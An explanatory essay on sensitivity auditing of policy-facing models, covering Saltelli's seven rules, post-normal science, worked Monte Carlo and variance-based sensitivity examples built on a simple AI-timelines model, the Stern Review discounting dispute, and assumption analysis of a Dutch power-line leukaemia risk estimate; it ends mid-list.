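# Sensitivity auditing and responsible modelling: checking the models that inform policy, with AI forecasts as test cases

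## What sensitivity auditing is and where it came from

Sensitivity auditing is a method for reviewing policy-facing models, meaning any mathematical model, index or metric whose results people use, or offer for use, in public decisions. Some of its seven rules are technical and concern how much a model's results change when its inputs change. Others concern who built the model, for what purpose, and what they left out. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) first set out the rules. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto in *Nature* with 22 authors, later put much of the same programme into five principles for the same kinds of model.

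One such result dates from the first months of COVID-19, when a team at Imperial College London estimated that the United Kingdom would see 510,000 deaths if nobody took steps against the epidemic. As Saltelli and colleagues point out in the manifesto, the team's own check on that figure varied only one parameter and gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. Anyone relying on the figure would need to know that range and how it changes when the other uncertain quantities vary too. They would also need to know who decided what the model should count, because intensive-care beds, employment and civil liberties were also at stake, and a death toll doesn't measure them.

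### Models, inputs and two kinds of analysis

A model here is a set of equations or rules, usually a computer program, that represents some part of the world. It takes in numbers, called inputs, and calculates other numbers, called outputs. A parameter is an input that sets the size or strength of something inside the model, such as the share of infected people who die.

*Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard ways to study uncertainty in a model's inputs. In uncertainty analysis, the modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, which may reflect measurement error, natural variation or disagreement among experts. The modeller then runs the model many times with values drawn from those distributions, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the output is. Sensitivity analysis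 identifies which inputs cause most of that spread.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a model estimates deaths by multiplying a population of one million by the share who catch a disease and the share of those who die of it. The share infected could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, and the death rate among them anywhere from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Deaths then lie between 3,000 and 8,000, which is a crude uncertainty analysis. If the death rate is held at its midpoint and only the share infected varies, deaths range from 4,500 to 6,000. If the share infected is held at its midpoint and only the death rate varies, they range from 3,500 to 7,000. The death rate matters more, so a health ministry with money for one further study should spend it on measuring the death rate. Neither range reaches the extremes of 3,000 and 8,000, which is one reason specialists prefer global sensitivity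 analysis, where all the uncertain inputs vary together.

Both techniques depend on judgements about which inputs to treat as uncertain, what distribution each should have and where the boundary of the model lies. Lo Piano and colleagues observe that a modeller's discipline, values or interests may influence these judgements. Nor can either technique detect effects that the model leaves out. If the disease in the example also disables many of the people who survive it, varying the inputs will not reveal this, because the model does not include disability. Sensitivity auditing is an attempt to examine such modelling choices.

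### Post-normal science

The reasons for going beyond the technical analysis come from older work. Silvio Funtowicz, a philosopher of science, and Jerome Ravetz, a historian and philosopher of science, used the name "post-normal science" for inquiry into issues where, in their words, facts are "uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They chose the name in contrast to "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) describe normal science as work in which scientists handle uncertainty by habit and leave values unspoken.

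They place problems on a diagram with two axes, one for how uncertain and complex the system is and one for the decision stakes, meaning all the costs, benefits and value commitments of the people involved. When both are low, the standard procedures of applied science are enough. As either rises, the problem calls for the kind of personal judgement that a doctor or an engineer gives a client. When either becomes high, the problem is post-normal, so the category is wide enough to include questions where the facts are fairly solid but the interests are bitterly opposed. Funtowicz, in a later short guide, gives sea-level rise and COVID-19 as examples and insists that post-normal science complements expertise rather than replacing it.

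In 1993, Funtowicz and Ravetz complained that the inputs to the computer models used in policy may be no more than guesses collected from experts, and that modellers may have nothing to compare their outputs with except the outputs of other, equally untestable models. Weather forecasting, the manifesto's own example of good modelling, is different because modellers have checked millions of forecasts against the weather that followed. A model of an event that will happen only once, or a century from now, can't build up such a record. People then have to judge the quality of its answer largely by how it was produced, which raises the question of who should do the judging.

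Funtowicz and Ravetz propose an extended peer community, in which everyone with a stake in a question, not only accredited experts, helps judge the evidence. Lo Piano and colleagues mention whistleblowers, investigative journalists and lay citizens alongside academics. One reason to include people who live with a problem is that they know local conditions, which can show which data are sound. Funtowicz adds that they hold "extended facts", such as anecdotes and informal surveys. He grants that they lack theory and are biased by self-interest, but replies that specialists lack practical knowledge and have biases of their own. His reply is fair, but it shows only that both groups are fallible, not that their errors cancel when they work together.

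### From a notation to a checklist

*Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) had already proposed a forerunner of the audit, a notation called NUSAP. It attaches five entries to a quantity: the numeral, its unit, its spread (the error), an assessment of its reliability, and a pedigree that describes how people arrived at it. If someone claims from tree rings that the northern hemisphere averaged 14.1°C in the year 1300, the pedigree would record how closely the rings track temperature and whether anyone has compared the figure with independent measurements.

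Saltelli and his three co-authors, one of them Funtowicz, extended this concern from single numbers to whole models in the 2012 paper. Its title comes from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which the parish rector tries to confuse young Renzo with Latin and Renzo asks what he is supposed to make of the man's *latinorum*. Saltelli and his co-authors argued that mathematics can play the role in policy debates that Latin once played for the clergy and the elites, and quoted a 1981 warning that a complex simulation, with some fiddling, "can be made to produce virtually any desired behaviour". They also complained that even fellow modellers who ran a sensitivity analysis tended to do it badly, changing one input at a time, including in papers in *Science* and *Nature*. The journal version appeared in 2013, and later writers usually date the method to that year.

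In 2012, Saltelli and colleagues described the rules as a minimum of due diligence, with no guarantee against major blunders. Before the rules are applied, somebody must have identified an extended peer community and involved it through focus groups, juries, consensus workshops or interviews. On a strict reading, an analyst who works through the checklist alone has carried out only part of an audit.

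Saltelli and Funtowicz (2014) explained the method to a wider readership in *When All Models Are Wrong*, published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. The title borrows from the statistician George Box, who wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. In their account, "sensitivity" refers to the effort to understand the sources of uncertainty and their relative weight, and "auditing" refers to accountability towards policymakers and the public, who therefore need access to the model. Saltelli and Funtowicz compare the exercise to a tax audit because it comes after the developers have finished tuning the model and aims to keep modellers honest rather than to improve the model. The comparison is a little loose, since their own fourth rule tells modellers to examine their assumptions before they publish, which is closer to keeping good accounts than to being audited.

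In March 2020, *Post-Normal Pandemics* (Waltner-Toews, Biggeri and colleagues, 2020) argued that COVID-19 had exposed a failing contract between science and society. Funtowicz, Ravetz and Saltelli were among its nine authors. The manifesto followed in Nature on 25 June. Ravetz signed it, but Funtowicz did not. Other signatories included the economist John Kay, the historian Theodore Porter and the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. The phrase "sensitivity auditing" does not appear in its three pages. Its authors ask for new social norms to stop modellers from projecting more certainty than their models deserve, and politicians from shifting responsibility on to a model of their choosing. They say they are not calling for an end to quantification.

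Lo Piano and colleagues, with Saltelli again among them, published the fullest demonstration in 2022, by which time the European Commission had taken the method into its guidelines for impact assessment. They applied all seven rules to six cases:

- economic evaluations of nutrition and public health
- the Ecological Footprint, an indicator of human demand on nature
- global models of water for irrigation
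- models of how societies and water systems affect each other
- a study of food security in 2050
- PISA, the OECD's test of fifteen-year-olds

Two of these are not models in the narrow sense. The paper includes them because an indicator or a ranking also depends on modelling choices that a precise number hides. The two water cases were new, and the other four drew on published audits. The paper is useful as a demonstration of what the rules can reveal, but it is weaker as a test of them, because advocates of the method chose the cases and did the auditing, partly to teach the method. Nobody checked whether a second team would reach the same findings.

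### The two lists side by side

The table follows the 2022 wording of the rules and gives one plain question for each. The last column follows Lo Piano and colleagues' comparison of the rules with the manifesto.

| Item | Plain question | Counterpart in the other list |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity auditing** | | |
| 1. Check for rhetorical use of mathematics | Is the model bigger than the task needs, or does it go beyond what it was built for? | Mind the hubris |
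| 2. Hunt for assumptions | What did the modellers take for granted, openly or silently? | Mind the assumptions |
| 3. Detect garbage in, garbage out | Did anyone shrink or inflate the uncertainty of the inputs? | Mind the unknowns |
| 4. Anticipate criticism | Did the modellers look for their weak points before publishing? | None |
| 5. Aim for transparency | Can outsiders see how the model reaches its answer? | A phrase in the manifesto's introduction |
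| 6. Do the right sums | Does the model address the problem people actually have? | Mind the framing |
| 7. Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Did the modellers vary everything uncertain together? | A passage under "Mind the assumptions" |
| **The manifesto** | | |
| Mind the assumptions | Do the assumptions hold in this setting, and how much does the answer depend on them? | Rules 2 and 7 |
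| Mind the hubris | Does the extra detail reduce the error or add to it? | Rule 1 |
| Mind the framing | Whose interests and values shaped the model? | Rule 6 |
| Mind the consequences | What does the number do once people start repeating it? | None |
| Mind the unknowns | What do the modellers not know, and do they admit it? | Rule 3 |

The seven rules and the manifesto's principles do not match one to one. "Anticipate criticism" has no counterpart in the manifesto, and "Mind the consequences" has no row of its own in the 2022 comparison. The rules do cover part of "Mind the consequences", because much of what the manifesto says there is about false precision, with the 510,000 deaths as its example, and Saltelli and Funtowicz had dealt with false precision in 2014 under rule 3. But none of the seven rules covers what happens to a number once it is in use. The manifesto raises the concern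 that once a figure becomes prominent, other estimates and explanations are overlooked. Lo Piano and colleagues notice something similar with PISA, whose scores became a target of policy and so a poorer measure, but they mention this in their discussion and not under any rule.

The gap on the other side reflects the fact that Saltelli and his colleagues designed the rules for modellers who would face opponents. When a hostile outsider exposes a fragile assumption, the modellers have great difficulty restoring trust in the result, even if the model was otherwise sound. Under rule 4, modellers should therefore find such assumptions before their critics do. Lo Piano and colleagues accept that both sides in a dispute may use the checklist, one to build a defensible model and the other to attack it. They count this as an advantage because each side then has to engage with the other's evidence.

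The wording of the rules has also changed. In 2014, the first rule began with questions about who owns the model and what the owner's interests are. The 2022 version has questions about the model's size and scope but none about ownership, so an auditor who works only from the later list could overlook the owner's interests.

### A second use of the name, and the AI quantities

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use the same name for a different activity. They audit large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, when used to make decisions about people. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as gender, push the activity along that direction, and measure whether the decision changes. In four simulated tasks (trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis), they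 found that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where ordinary tests on the input text suggested little or no bias. They cite the 2013 version of the Latinorum paper, present their work as an extension of its idea, and begin by asking what the system is for and whom it affects. But they audit the behaviour of one AI system, while Saltelli's auditing covers the whole process by which people arrive at a number and use it in policy.

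Forecasts of AI progress are numbers of that second sort. Three terms recur in them. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double. A timelines model estimates when AI will reach a named capability, and one way to build it is to extrapolate the growth of the time horizon. Nobody appears to have published a sensitivity audit of such a forecast, so applying the seven rules to one goes further than Saltelli and his co-authors have.

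A minimal timelines model has three inputs: today's time horizon, the doubling time, and the horizon at which the capability counts as reached. With invented values of one hour, six months and 160 hours (roughly a working month), getting from 1 to 160 hours takes log₂ 160, or about 7.3, doublings, which is about 44 months. If the doubling time is four months instead, it takes about 29 months. A modeller can vary all three inputs in this way, but doing so doesn't test the assumption that the doubling time stays constant, because that assumption is part of the formula.

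## How to test what a model's answer depends on

Rule 4, on anticipating criticism, depends on rule 7, on thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses, because a modeller who has done the analyses badly will not know which assumptions the results are sensitive to. In 2012, Saltelli and colleagues supported rule 4 with a commandment from Peter Kennedy's econometrics textbook, "Thou shall confess in the presence of sensitivity", and its corollary, to anticipate criticism.

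In their original rule 7, which was more specific than the current wording, Saltelli and colleagues told the modeller to analyse the single output on which the policy argument rests, and to cover the whole chain of calculation at once instead of one sub-model at a time. If the modeller has several scenarios, the choice of scenario becomes another uncertain input in the same analysis. They borrowed a comparison from Sam Savage's book *The Flaw of Averages*, in which shaking one stair at a time is a poor test of whether a scaffold made of several joined stairs will stand.

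### A Monte Carlo analysis, step by step

A Monte Carlo analysis runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs, as in the uncertainty analysis described earlier. Saltelli (2016), in slides for a conference on sensitivity analysis, listed six steps from the European Commission's guidelines. A simpler version of the earlier timelines model can illustrate them. In this version, the waiting time equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed, and all the numbers are invented.

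1. Choose one output, here the waiting time in months.
2. Discuss with other people which inputs may matter. Here they are the doubling time and the number of doublings.
3. Agree on a distribution for each input, again with outsiders taking part. Suppose the group settles on 4 to 8 months for the doubling time and 5 to 15 for the number of doublings, with every value in each range equally likely.
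4. Draw a large sample, say 10,000 pairs of values.
5. Run the model for each pair. A draw of 5.2 months and 11 doublings gives 57.2 months.
6. Examine the 10,000 results. Their spread is the uncertainty of the prediction, and their relation to each input shows how much that input matters.

For these ranges, the mean wait is 60 months and the standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the mean) is about 21 months.

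The computer does steps 4 and 5, and people do the rest. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied seven methods to three environmental models and found that the choice of input ranges was critical for all of them. They recommend checking whether the outputs look sensible before calculating anything from them, and they expect to repeat the steps. In their study, the specialists who used the models changed their minds about which inputs to include after seeing the first results.

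Saltelli (2017), in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?*, goes further and proposes that every model run, even during development, should take a sample of inputs and return a sample of outputs. The modeller would then always see how much the answer depends on the inputs. He considers this feasible for most models with present computers.

### How much of the spread each input causes

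Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures the spread of the output by its variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean, and divides that variance among the inputs. The calculation is short enough to do by hand if each input has only two possible values. Suppose the doubling time is either 4 or 8 months and the number of doublings is either 5 or 15, with all four combinations equally likely.

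| Waiting time in months | 5 doublings | 15 doublings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 4 months | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Mean | 30 | 90 | 60 |

The four outcomes lie 40, 20, 0 and 60 months from the mean of 60. The variance, which is the average of the squared distances, is 1,400.

The first-order index measures the share of this variance that an input causes by itself:

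S_i = V(E(Y|X_i)) / V(Y)

Y is the output and X_i is the input being tested. E(Y|X_i) is the mean of the output when X_i is fixed at one value and the other inputs vary. The outer V is the variance of those means across the possible values of X_i, and V(Y) is the total variance of the output. For the doubling time, the means are 40 and 80. Each is 20 from the overall mean, so their variance is 400. Dividing that by the total variance of 1,400 gives an index of 0.29. For the number of doublings, the means are 30 and 90, their variance is 900, and the index is 0.64.

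*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) explains the index as the expected fraction by which the variance would fall if someone could fix the input. This fraction is an average because the change in variance depends on the value at which the input is fixed. If the doubling time turned out to be 4 months, the variance would drop from 1,400 to 400. If it turned out to be 8 months, the possible waits would be 40 and 120 months and the variance would rise to 1,600. The average of 400 and 1,600 is 1,000, which is 29 per cent below 1,400.

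The two first-order shares add up to 0.93. The remaining 0.07 is interaction, the part of the variance that arises because the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. For example, a longer doubling time adds 20 months to the wait when 5 doublings remain, but 60 months when 15 remain.

A second measure, the total-order index, counts an input's own effect together with every interaction in which it takes part:

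T_i = E(V(Y|X_~i)) / V(Y)

X_~i stands for all the inputs except X_i. V(Y|X_~i) is the variance of Y when only X_i varies, and E averages this over the values that the other inputs can take. With 5 doublings, the wait is either 20 or 40 months depending on the doubling time, which gives a variance of 100. With 15 doublings, it is either 60 or 120 months, which gives a variance of 900. The average is 500, so the total-order index of the doubling time is 500 divided by 1,400, or 0.36. The same calculation for the number of doublings gives 0.71. The two indices sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

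An organisation that wants to reduce its uncertainty through further research should start with the input that has the highest first-order index, here the number of doublings. A modeller who wants to simplify a model by fixing an input at one value should check that the input's total-order index is close to zero, because an input can affect the output entirely through interactions with other inputs. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs that can each be +1 or −1, both first-order indices are zero even though the two inputs together completely determine the output.

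A realistic model has too many combinations of input values to run them all. One way to estimate the first-order index is to sort the Monte Carlo runs by the value of one input, cut the list into slices, take the mean output in each slice and calculate how much those means vary. This requires no further runs. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, recommend making more use of an ordinary Monte Carlo sample in this way, because large models take a lot of computing time to run.

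Anderson and colleagues also point out two weaknesses of variance-based methods. Variance is a poor summary when the results are lopsided or fall into separate clusters, and it can't be divided cleanly into shares when inputs are correlated. They therefore add a measure called delta, which compares the whole distribution of the output with its distribution once an input is known. Delta stays the same if the gaps between outcomes change but their order doesn't. The choice of measure can change the answer. In the two-by-two example, delta is 0.5 for both inputs, while the first-order index is more than twice as high for the number of doublings as for the doubling time.

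Saltelli complained in 2017 that there are so many measures that an analyst can pick one arbitrarily, and he wanted clear guidance on when to use each. Newman and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that the methods they compared mostly ranked the inputs of their three models in similar orders. The input distributions may deserve more attention than the choice of measure. The Monte Carlo example above used the same input ranges as the table but let the inputs take any value between the limits, and that change alone lowered the variance from 1,400 to about 444 and the interaction from 7 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

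### What one-at-a-time changes miss

A one-at-a-time analysis changes one input from its baseline value and holds the others fixed. If the baseline is the 20-month case, the doubling time is 4 months and 5 doublings remain. Lengthening the doubling time to 8 months adds 20 months to the wait, and raising the number of doublings to 15 adds 40. Adding both effects to the baseline gives 80 months, but the model gives 120 when both inputs change. The extra 40 months arise because each of the ten additional doublings takes four months longer than in the baseline. A modeller who reported only the single changes would put the longest wait at 60 months, half the model's maximum.

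The result also depends on the starting point. From a baseline of 120 months, the single changes shorten the wait by 60 and 80 months, so adding them gives a predicted wait of minus 20 months.

Changing one input at a time is defensible if the modeller knows that the model is a simple product, because the separate effects can then be combined as ratios. Doubling the doubling time and tripling the number of doublings multiplies the result by six, from 20 to 120. One-at-a-time changes are also adequate for a linear model, in which each input adds a fixed amount per unit regardless of the others. In both cases, the modeller must know the model's structure well enough to rule out other interactions. That is rarely possible with hundreds of equations, which is why the modeller needs the analysis.

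The problem grows with the number of inputs. The ranges of two inputs can be drawn as the sides of a square, those of three as the sides of a cube, and those of more as the sides of a higher-dimensional cube. A modeller who starts from the centre and changes one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme together. All the points reached lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills 79 per cent of the space in two dimensions, where it is a circle, 52 per cent in three, and only 0.25 per cent in ten. Even these figures overstate how much the method covers, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and their co-authors note, because the modeller explores only a cross of straight lines inside the ball.

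The percentages are shares of volume, and they equal shares of probability only if the inputs are independent and every value is equally likely. If the values cluster near the middle of their ranges, the corners hold a smaller share of the probability than of the volume, but they can still contain the cases that matter. In Saltelli's 2017 example of a chemical reactor, an analyst who never combines unfavourable conditions may miss the combination that sets off a runaway reaction.

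The preprint of the same review (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) lists several practical reasons why modellers prefer the simpler method. When only one input has changed, the modeller knows what caused the change in the output. Modellers also trust their baseline and don't like to stray far from it, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. Saltelli and his co-authors regard the crashes as an argument for global analysis, because running one usually reveals errors in the model.

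### How common the problem is

For the 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues searched the Scopus database for English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 with "sensitivity analysis", "uncertainty" and "model" or "modelling" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found about 6,000 and took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas, because they reasoned that ordinary practice in a field is unlikely to be better than practice in its most cited papers. After removing overlaps, they read 324 papers. They discarded 44 that contained neither a sensitivity analysis nor an uncertainty analysis, or that varied only one input, and kept 280.

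They defined a global method generously. They counted any approach that moves inputs together, even a Monte Carlo run followed by a look at scatterplots, and methods that change one input at a time but repeat this from many starting points. They still concluded that 42 per cent of the papers failed the elementary requirement to explore the range of the inputs properly.

That percentage depends on how one treats unclear cases. In the preprint, Saltelli and colleagues counted 57 papers that had definitely used a one-at-a-time method on a nonlinear model, and 125 in which they could not identify the method or could not tell whether the model was linear. The failure rate is 20 per cent if the unclear papers count as passes, 37 per cent if they are left out, and 65 per cent if they count as failures. The lowest rate is the safest to quote for papers with a demonstrable error. The highest also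 includes highly cited papers that did not make clear to readers what the modellers had done, which is a different but also serious problem.

Practice varied widely between fields. More than 70 per cent of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global sensitivity analysis, compared with about 10 per cent in pharmacology and toxicology. Rates were also fairly low in earth and environmental science, even though the field uses large models. In medicine, the reviewers often found a sound Monte Carlo uncertainty analysis alongside a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, although the modellers could have used the Monte Carlo runs to rank their inputs. Another 24 of the 280 papers contained only an uncertainty analysis, labelled as a sensitivity analysis.

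An older and much more dramatic figure still circulates. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a research note from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, reported Saltelli's observation that 96 per cent of published sensitivity analyses were erroneous. A keyword count he published with two colleagues the same year also suggested that global methods were rare. In the preprint, Saltelli and his co-authors explain that such a count misleads because many papers that mention sensitivity analysis are about something else, and modellers who use a simple global method may not name it. Reading the papers instead gave a considerably better picture.

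The problem seems to have persisted. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Sensitivity auditing* that inadequate designs were still fairly common across fields, citing the two earlier surveys and a 2022 survey by Lo Piano and Benini. All three surveys had an advocate of global methods among their authors. The 2017 preprint acknowledges this and describes its authors as a concerned group of scholars who cannot speak for everyone in the field.

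### The Stern Review dispute

The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government, shows how these technical points affect a political argument. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) describe it as condensing a complex problem into two numbers, the cost of cutting emissions and the cost of climate change. Stern concluded that cutting emissions soon would be cheaper. But most of the costs of cutting come earlier than most of the damage, so the comparison depends on how one weighs the future against the present.

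Economists do this by discounting, which reverses the calculation of interest. As *Debating Climate Economics* explains, £103 a year from now is worth £100 today at a discount rate of 3 per cent. Stern's preferred rate was 1.4 per cent, well below the rates in earlier climate models. The difference is trivial over a year but large over a century. Damage of £1 million in 100 years has a present value of about £249,000 at 1.4 per cent and £52,000 at 3 per cent. For the same damage in 200 years, the values are about £62,000 and £2,700. The economist William Nordhaus, whose own model favoured slower cuts, blamed the Review's results on "an extreme assumption about discounting".

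Quiggin (2006), in the blog post *Sensitivity analysis*, traced most of the argument to one component of the discount rate, the pure rate of time preference. This is the extent to which people discount costs and benefits simply because they lie in the future and may fall on somebody else. Stern set this rate near zero, allowing only for the chance that nobody will be alive to experience those costs and benefits. The reason for doing so is that a person's date of birth is a poor reason to care less about what happens to them. Mityakov and Rühl thought that a rate near zero discriminates against people alive today.

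In 2010, Saltelli and the economist Béatrice d'Hombres criticised how both camps had used their models, rather than Stern's choice of rate. As Saltelli and colleagues summarised it two years later, both Stern's team and its opponents took highly uncertain numbers, including discount rates, at face value and stretched a cost-benefit analysis over two centuries. Neither side had a properly designed sensitivity analysis, so each appeared to be using a model to promote a position it already held, while keeping the uncertainty in its inputs artificially small.

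Anderson and colleagues, who reviewed the same exchange, agree that Stern's team, Nordhaus and the other participants all changed one factor at a time. They report Saltelli and d'Hombres' conclusion that, for this reason, sensitivity analysis did not help any of them support their case. The timing of Stern's sensitivity analysis also counted against him under rule 4. According to Lo Piano and colleagues, he turned to it only after others had contested his results, and the analysis then looked weak.

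*Response to ‘The Stern Review’*, a reply in World Economics to two groups of critics, rejected the charge that the Review had hidden uncertainty. It argued that the Review's assessment of climate impacts did not underestimate uncertainty, explained the sources of that uncertainty, and allowed for different paths of social and economic development. It also denied that the Review had ignored people's ability to adapt. This defence covers the physical and social effects of warming, but not whether anyone had tested the final cost comparison by varying those effects and the discount rate together.

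Saltelli and d'Hombres were right about the method, but their remedy has a problem when an input is a moral choice. It makes sense to draw the economy's future growth rate at random from a plausible range because the rate is unknown. But the pure rate of time preference is largely a moral choice, and drawing it at random mixes the results of several moral positions in one distribution. A person who firmly holds one of those positions has little reason to care about the mixture. It would be more informative to sample the factual inputs and show the full spread of results separately for each moral position. This departs from the 2012 version of rule 7, which puts all the scenarios into one analysis. The single analysis is still useful for showing how much of the disagreement comes from the moral choice.

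Saltelli went further, writing in 2017 that estimates of the cost of climate change are too uncertain to support any policy conclusion, though he allowed that people might still regard action as a moral imperative.

### Leamer's test, and what it leaves out

In 1990 the econometrician Edward Leamer proposed a test for whether an analysis of this kind supports a conclusion. The analyst selects a set of alternative assumptions and finds the range of conclusions they lead to. The conclusion is sturdy only if the assumptions are "wide enough to be credible" and the resulting range is "narrow enough to be useful". A modeller can easily meet one condition while failing the other, because narrow assumptions produce a neat answer and very wide ones produce an answer that nobody could object to or use.

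Whether a range of results is narrow enough to be useful depends on the decision. In the small timelines model, the wait ranges from 20 to 120 months. That is enough for a government that only needs to know whether to prepare within the next ten years, because all four outcomes fall within that time, but not for one deciding whether a new regulator must be ready in three years, because one outcome falls before that deadline and three fall after it. Leamer's test also gives no rule for what counts as credible, so somebody still has to judge whether the ranges of assumptions are wide enough.

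Leamer later suggested that researchers rarely use global methods because "their honesty seems destructive". A client who has paid for a cost-benefit analysis doesn't want to hear that the project might produce either a large loss or a large gain, so modellers may be tempted to trim the inputs until the result looks better. A scientist offered a more charitable explanation in *whether environmental modellers are wrong*, a PLOS blog post answering claims that modellers had political motives. An incomplete analysis may reflect a shortage of computing power, time or statistical expertise, and accusing people of bad faith is unlikely to persuade them to publish wider ranges. Trimmed inputs and an incomplete analysis can look the same in print, so an auditor would do better to ask how the modeller chose the ranges than to guess at motives.

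A model can pass Leamer's test and still be wrong. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledged this in 2012 by quoting the geologist Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, who warned that sensitivity analysis measures the effect of "the parameter in the equation", not of the parameter in nature. If the equation represents the world badly, so will the sensitivity indices, even if they describe the equation accurately.

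Changing an assumption in the timelines model can reverse which input matters more, even when the range of each input stays the same. Suppose that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, a kind of acceleration that the AI 2027 timelines model also allowed for. With the same inputs, the four waits become roughly 16, 33, 32 and 64 months. The first-order index of the doubling time, which now means the length of the first doubling, rises from 0.29 to 0.49, and that of the number of doublings falls from 0.64 to 0.45.

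A modeller who thinks of this possibility can add a third input that switches between steady and accelerating growth. If the two are equally likely, there are eight outcomes, and the switch accounts for 14 per cent of the variance by itself and 26 per cent with its interactions.

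## Hidden assumptions and how to find them

Rule 2 is to hunt for assumptions, because a modeller cannot test an assumption that nobody has noticed. Assumptions can be hard to notice because people may settle them before writing any equations, and the model's users may then forget them, as Saltelli and colleagues observed in 2012.

### What counts as an assumption

An assumption here is anything a modeller takes as given because the available knowledge doesn't settle it or because it simplifies the calculation. The epidemic example in the first section contains several kinds. Modellers state some assumptions, such as the range for the share infected, and leave others unstated, such as the assumption that survivors suffer no lasting harm. They also inherit assumptions with the numbers they take from other disciplines. If the death rate comes from a study of hospital patients, anyone who uses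 it assumes that those patients resemble infected people in general.

Any of these assumptions can also be value-laden, meaning that the choice depends partly on who makes it. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005) describes four influences on the choice: the analyst's political preferences, their discipline, a liking for a particular approach, and practical limits such as a deadline. A value-laden assumption in this sense need not be politically controversial.

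An uncertain parameter is a number the modeller can vary, but an assumption may not appear among the model's numbers at all, as with lasting disability in the epidemic example. According to *Towards a Synthesis*, a paper on applying the NUSAP notation to complex models, studies of uncertainty in environmental modelling have mainly dealt with parameters. Modellers can turn an assumption into an input, as with the switch between steady and accelerating growth. Conversely, a number they never vary works as an assumption, as the rate of acceleration did in the AI 2027 timelines model.

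### From a list to a revised calculation

Kloprogge and colleagues developed a procedure for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, now called PBL. It has five main stages.

1. **List the assumptions.** The analysts reconstruct the calculation from documents and interviews, and ask whether each assumption implies others. Colleagues, and preferably stakeholders too, check the list.
2. **Rank them by influence on the result.** A sensitivity analysis would be the best basis. But testing an assumption can require building another model, so the participants usually discuss and estimate its influence, and the organisers combine their individual rankings.
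3. **Judge how well founded the most influential ones are.** The participants score each on six criteria, using a version of the NUSAP pedigree. They consider how plausible the assumption is, how many alternatives there were, whether other experts would have chosen it, and whether stakeholders would have. They also consider how far a lack of data, time or money forced the choice, and how much room it left for the analyst's own views and interests.
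4. **Revise the calculation.** The minimum is a sensitivity analysis of the weakest assumptions. The analysts may also replace an assumption, or repeat the calculation with several alternatives and report all the results.
5. **Communicate.** Kloprogge and colleagues compare this to the leaflet that comes with a medicine. Readers should learn what the main assumptions are, what the alternatives were, why the analysts chose as they did and how robust the result is.

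Kloprogge and colleagues count seven steps because they divide the third stage into three. The scores measure how much room a choice left for the analyst's values, not whether those values affected it. Nobody could establish whether they did, since analysts are unaware of some influences on their own choices.

Assumptions that have both weak support and a strong influence on the result take priority. A guess that barely affects the answer does little harm, and an assumption that determines the answer is acceptable if the evidence for it is good. Kloprogge and colleagues plot each assumption's average score for support against its score for influence, and call the corner with weak support and strong influence the "danger zone".

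They tried the analysis on two indicators from a Dutch environmental forecast. They found 23 assumptions behind an estimate of how the growing season will change, and 24 behind an estimate of deaths and emergency hospital admissions due to ozone. Some of the weak assumptions were technical, such as that the global background level of ozone stays constant. Another was that the length of the growing season was relevant to report. An analyst could not have discovered that assumption by varying the model's inputs.

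### Power lines and childhood leukaemia

In 2000, the Health Council of the Netherlands, a scientific advisory body, concluded that childhood leukaemia was fairly consistently associated with living near overhead power lines. The environment ministry then asked RIVM, the national public health institute, how large the risk to the Dutch population would be if the lines were the cause. RIVM's calculation first appeared in *Magnetische velden van hoogspanningslijnen en leukemie bij kinderen* (van der Plas, Houthuijs and colleagues, 2001), and RIVM updated it in 2003. On that assumption, the lines would account for 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110.

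To reach this figure, RIVM estimated how far magnetic fields of different strengths extend from the lines and counted the homes in each zone. It assumed 2.6 residents and 0.49 children per home. For each field strength, it then applied a relative risk, the risk for exposed children divided by the risk for other children. These ratios came from two studies that pooled data from earlier research in several countries.

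The fullest account of the assumptions behind the figure is a Dutch report by de Jong, Wardekker and van der Sluijs (2010), *Onzekerheden en aannames in kwantitatieve analyse gezondheidsrisico van hoogspanningslijnen*. They used the method of Kloprogge and colleagues, with later refinements, and found 35 assumptions. Six experts then checked the list at a workshop and ranked the assumptions they considered most influential. These came out on top:

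1. Magnetic fields from power lines cause childhood leukaemia.
2. Power lines are the main reason why some children's exposure is higher than others'.
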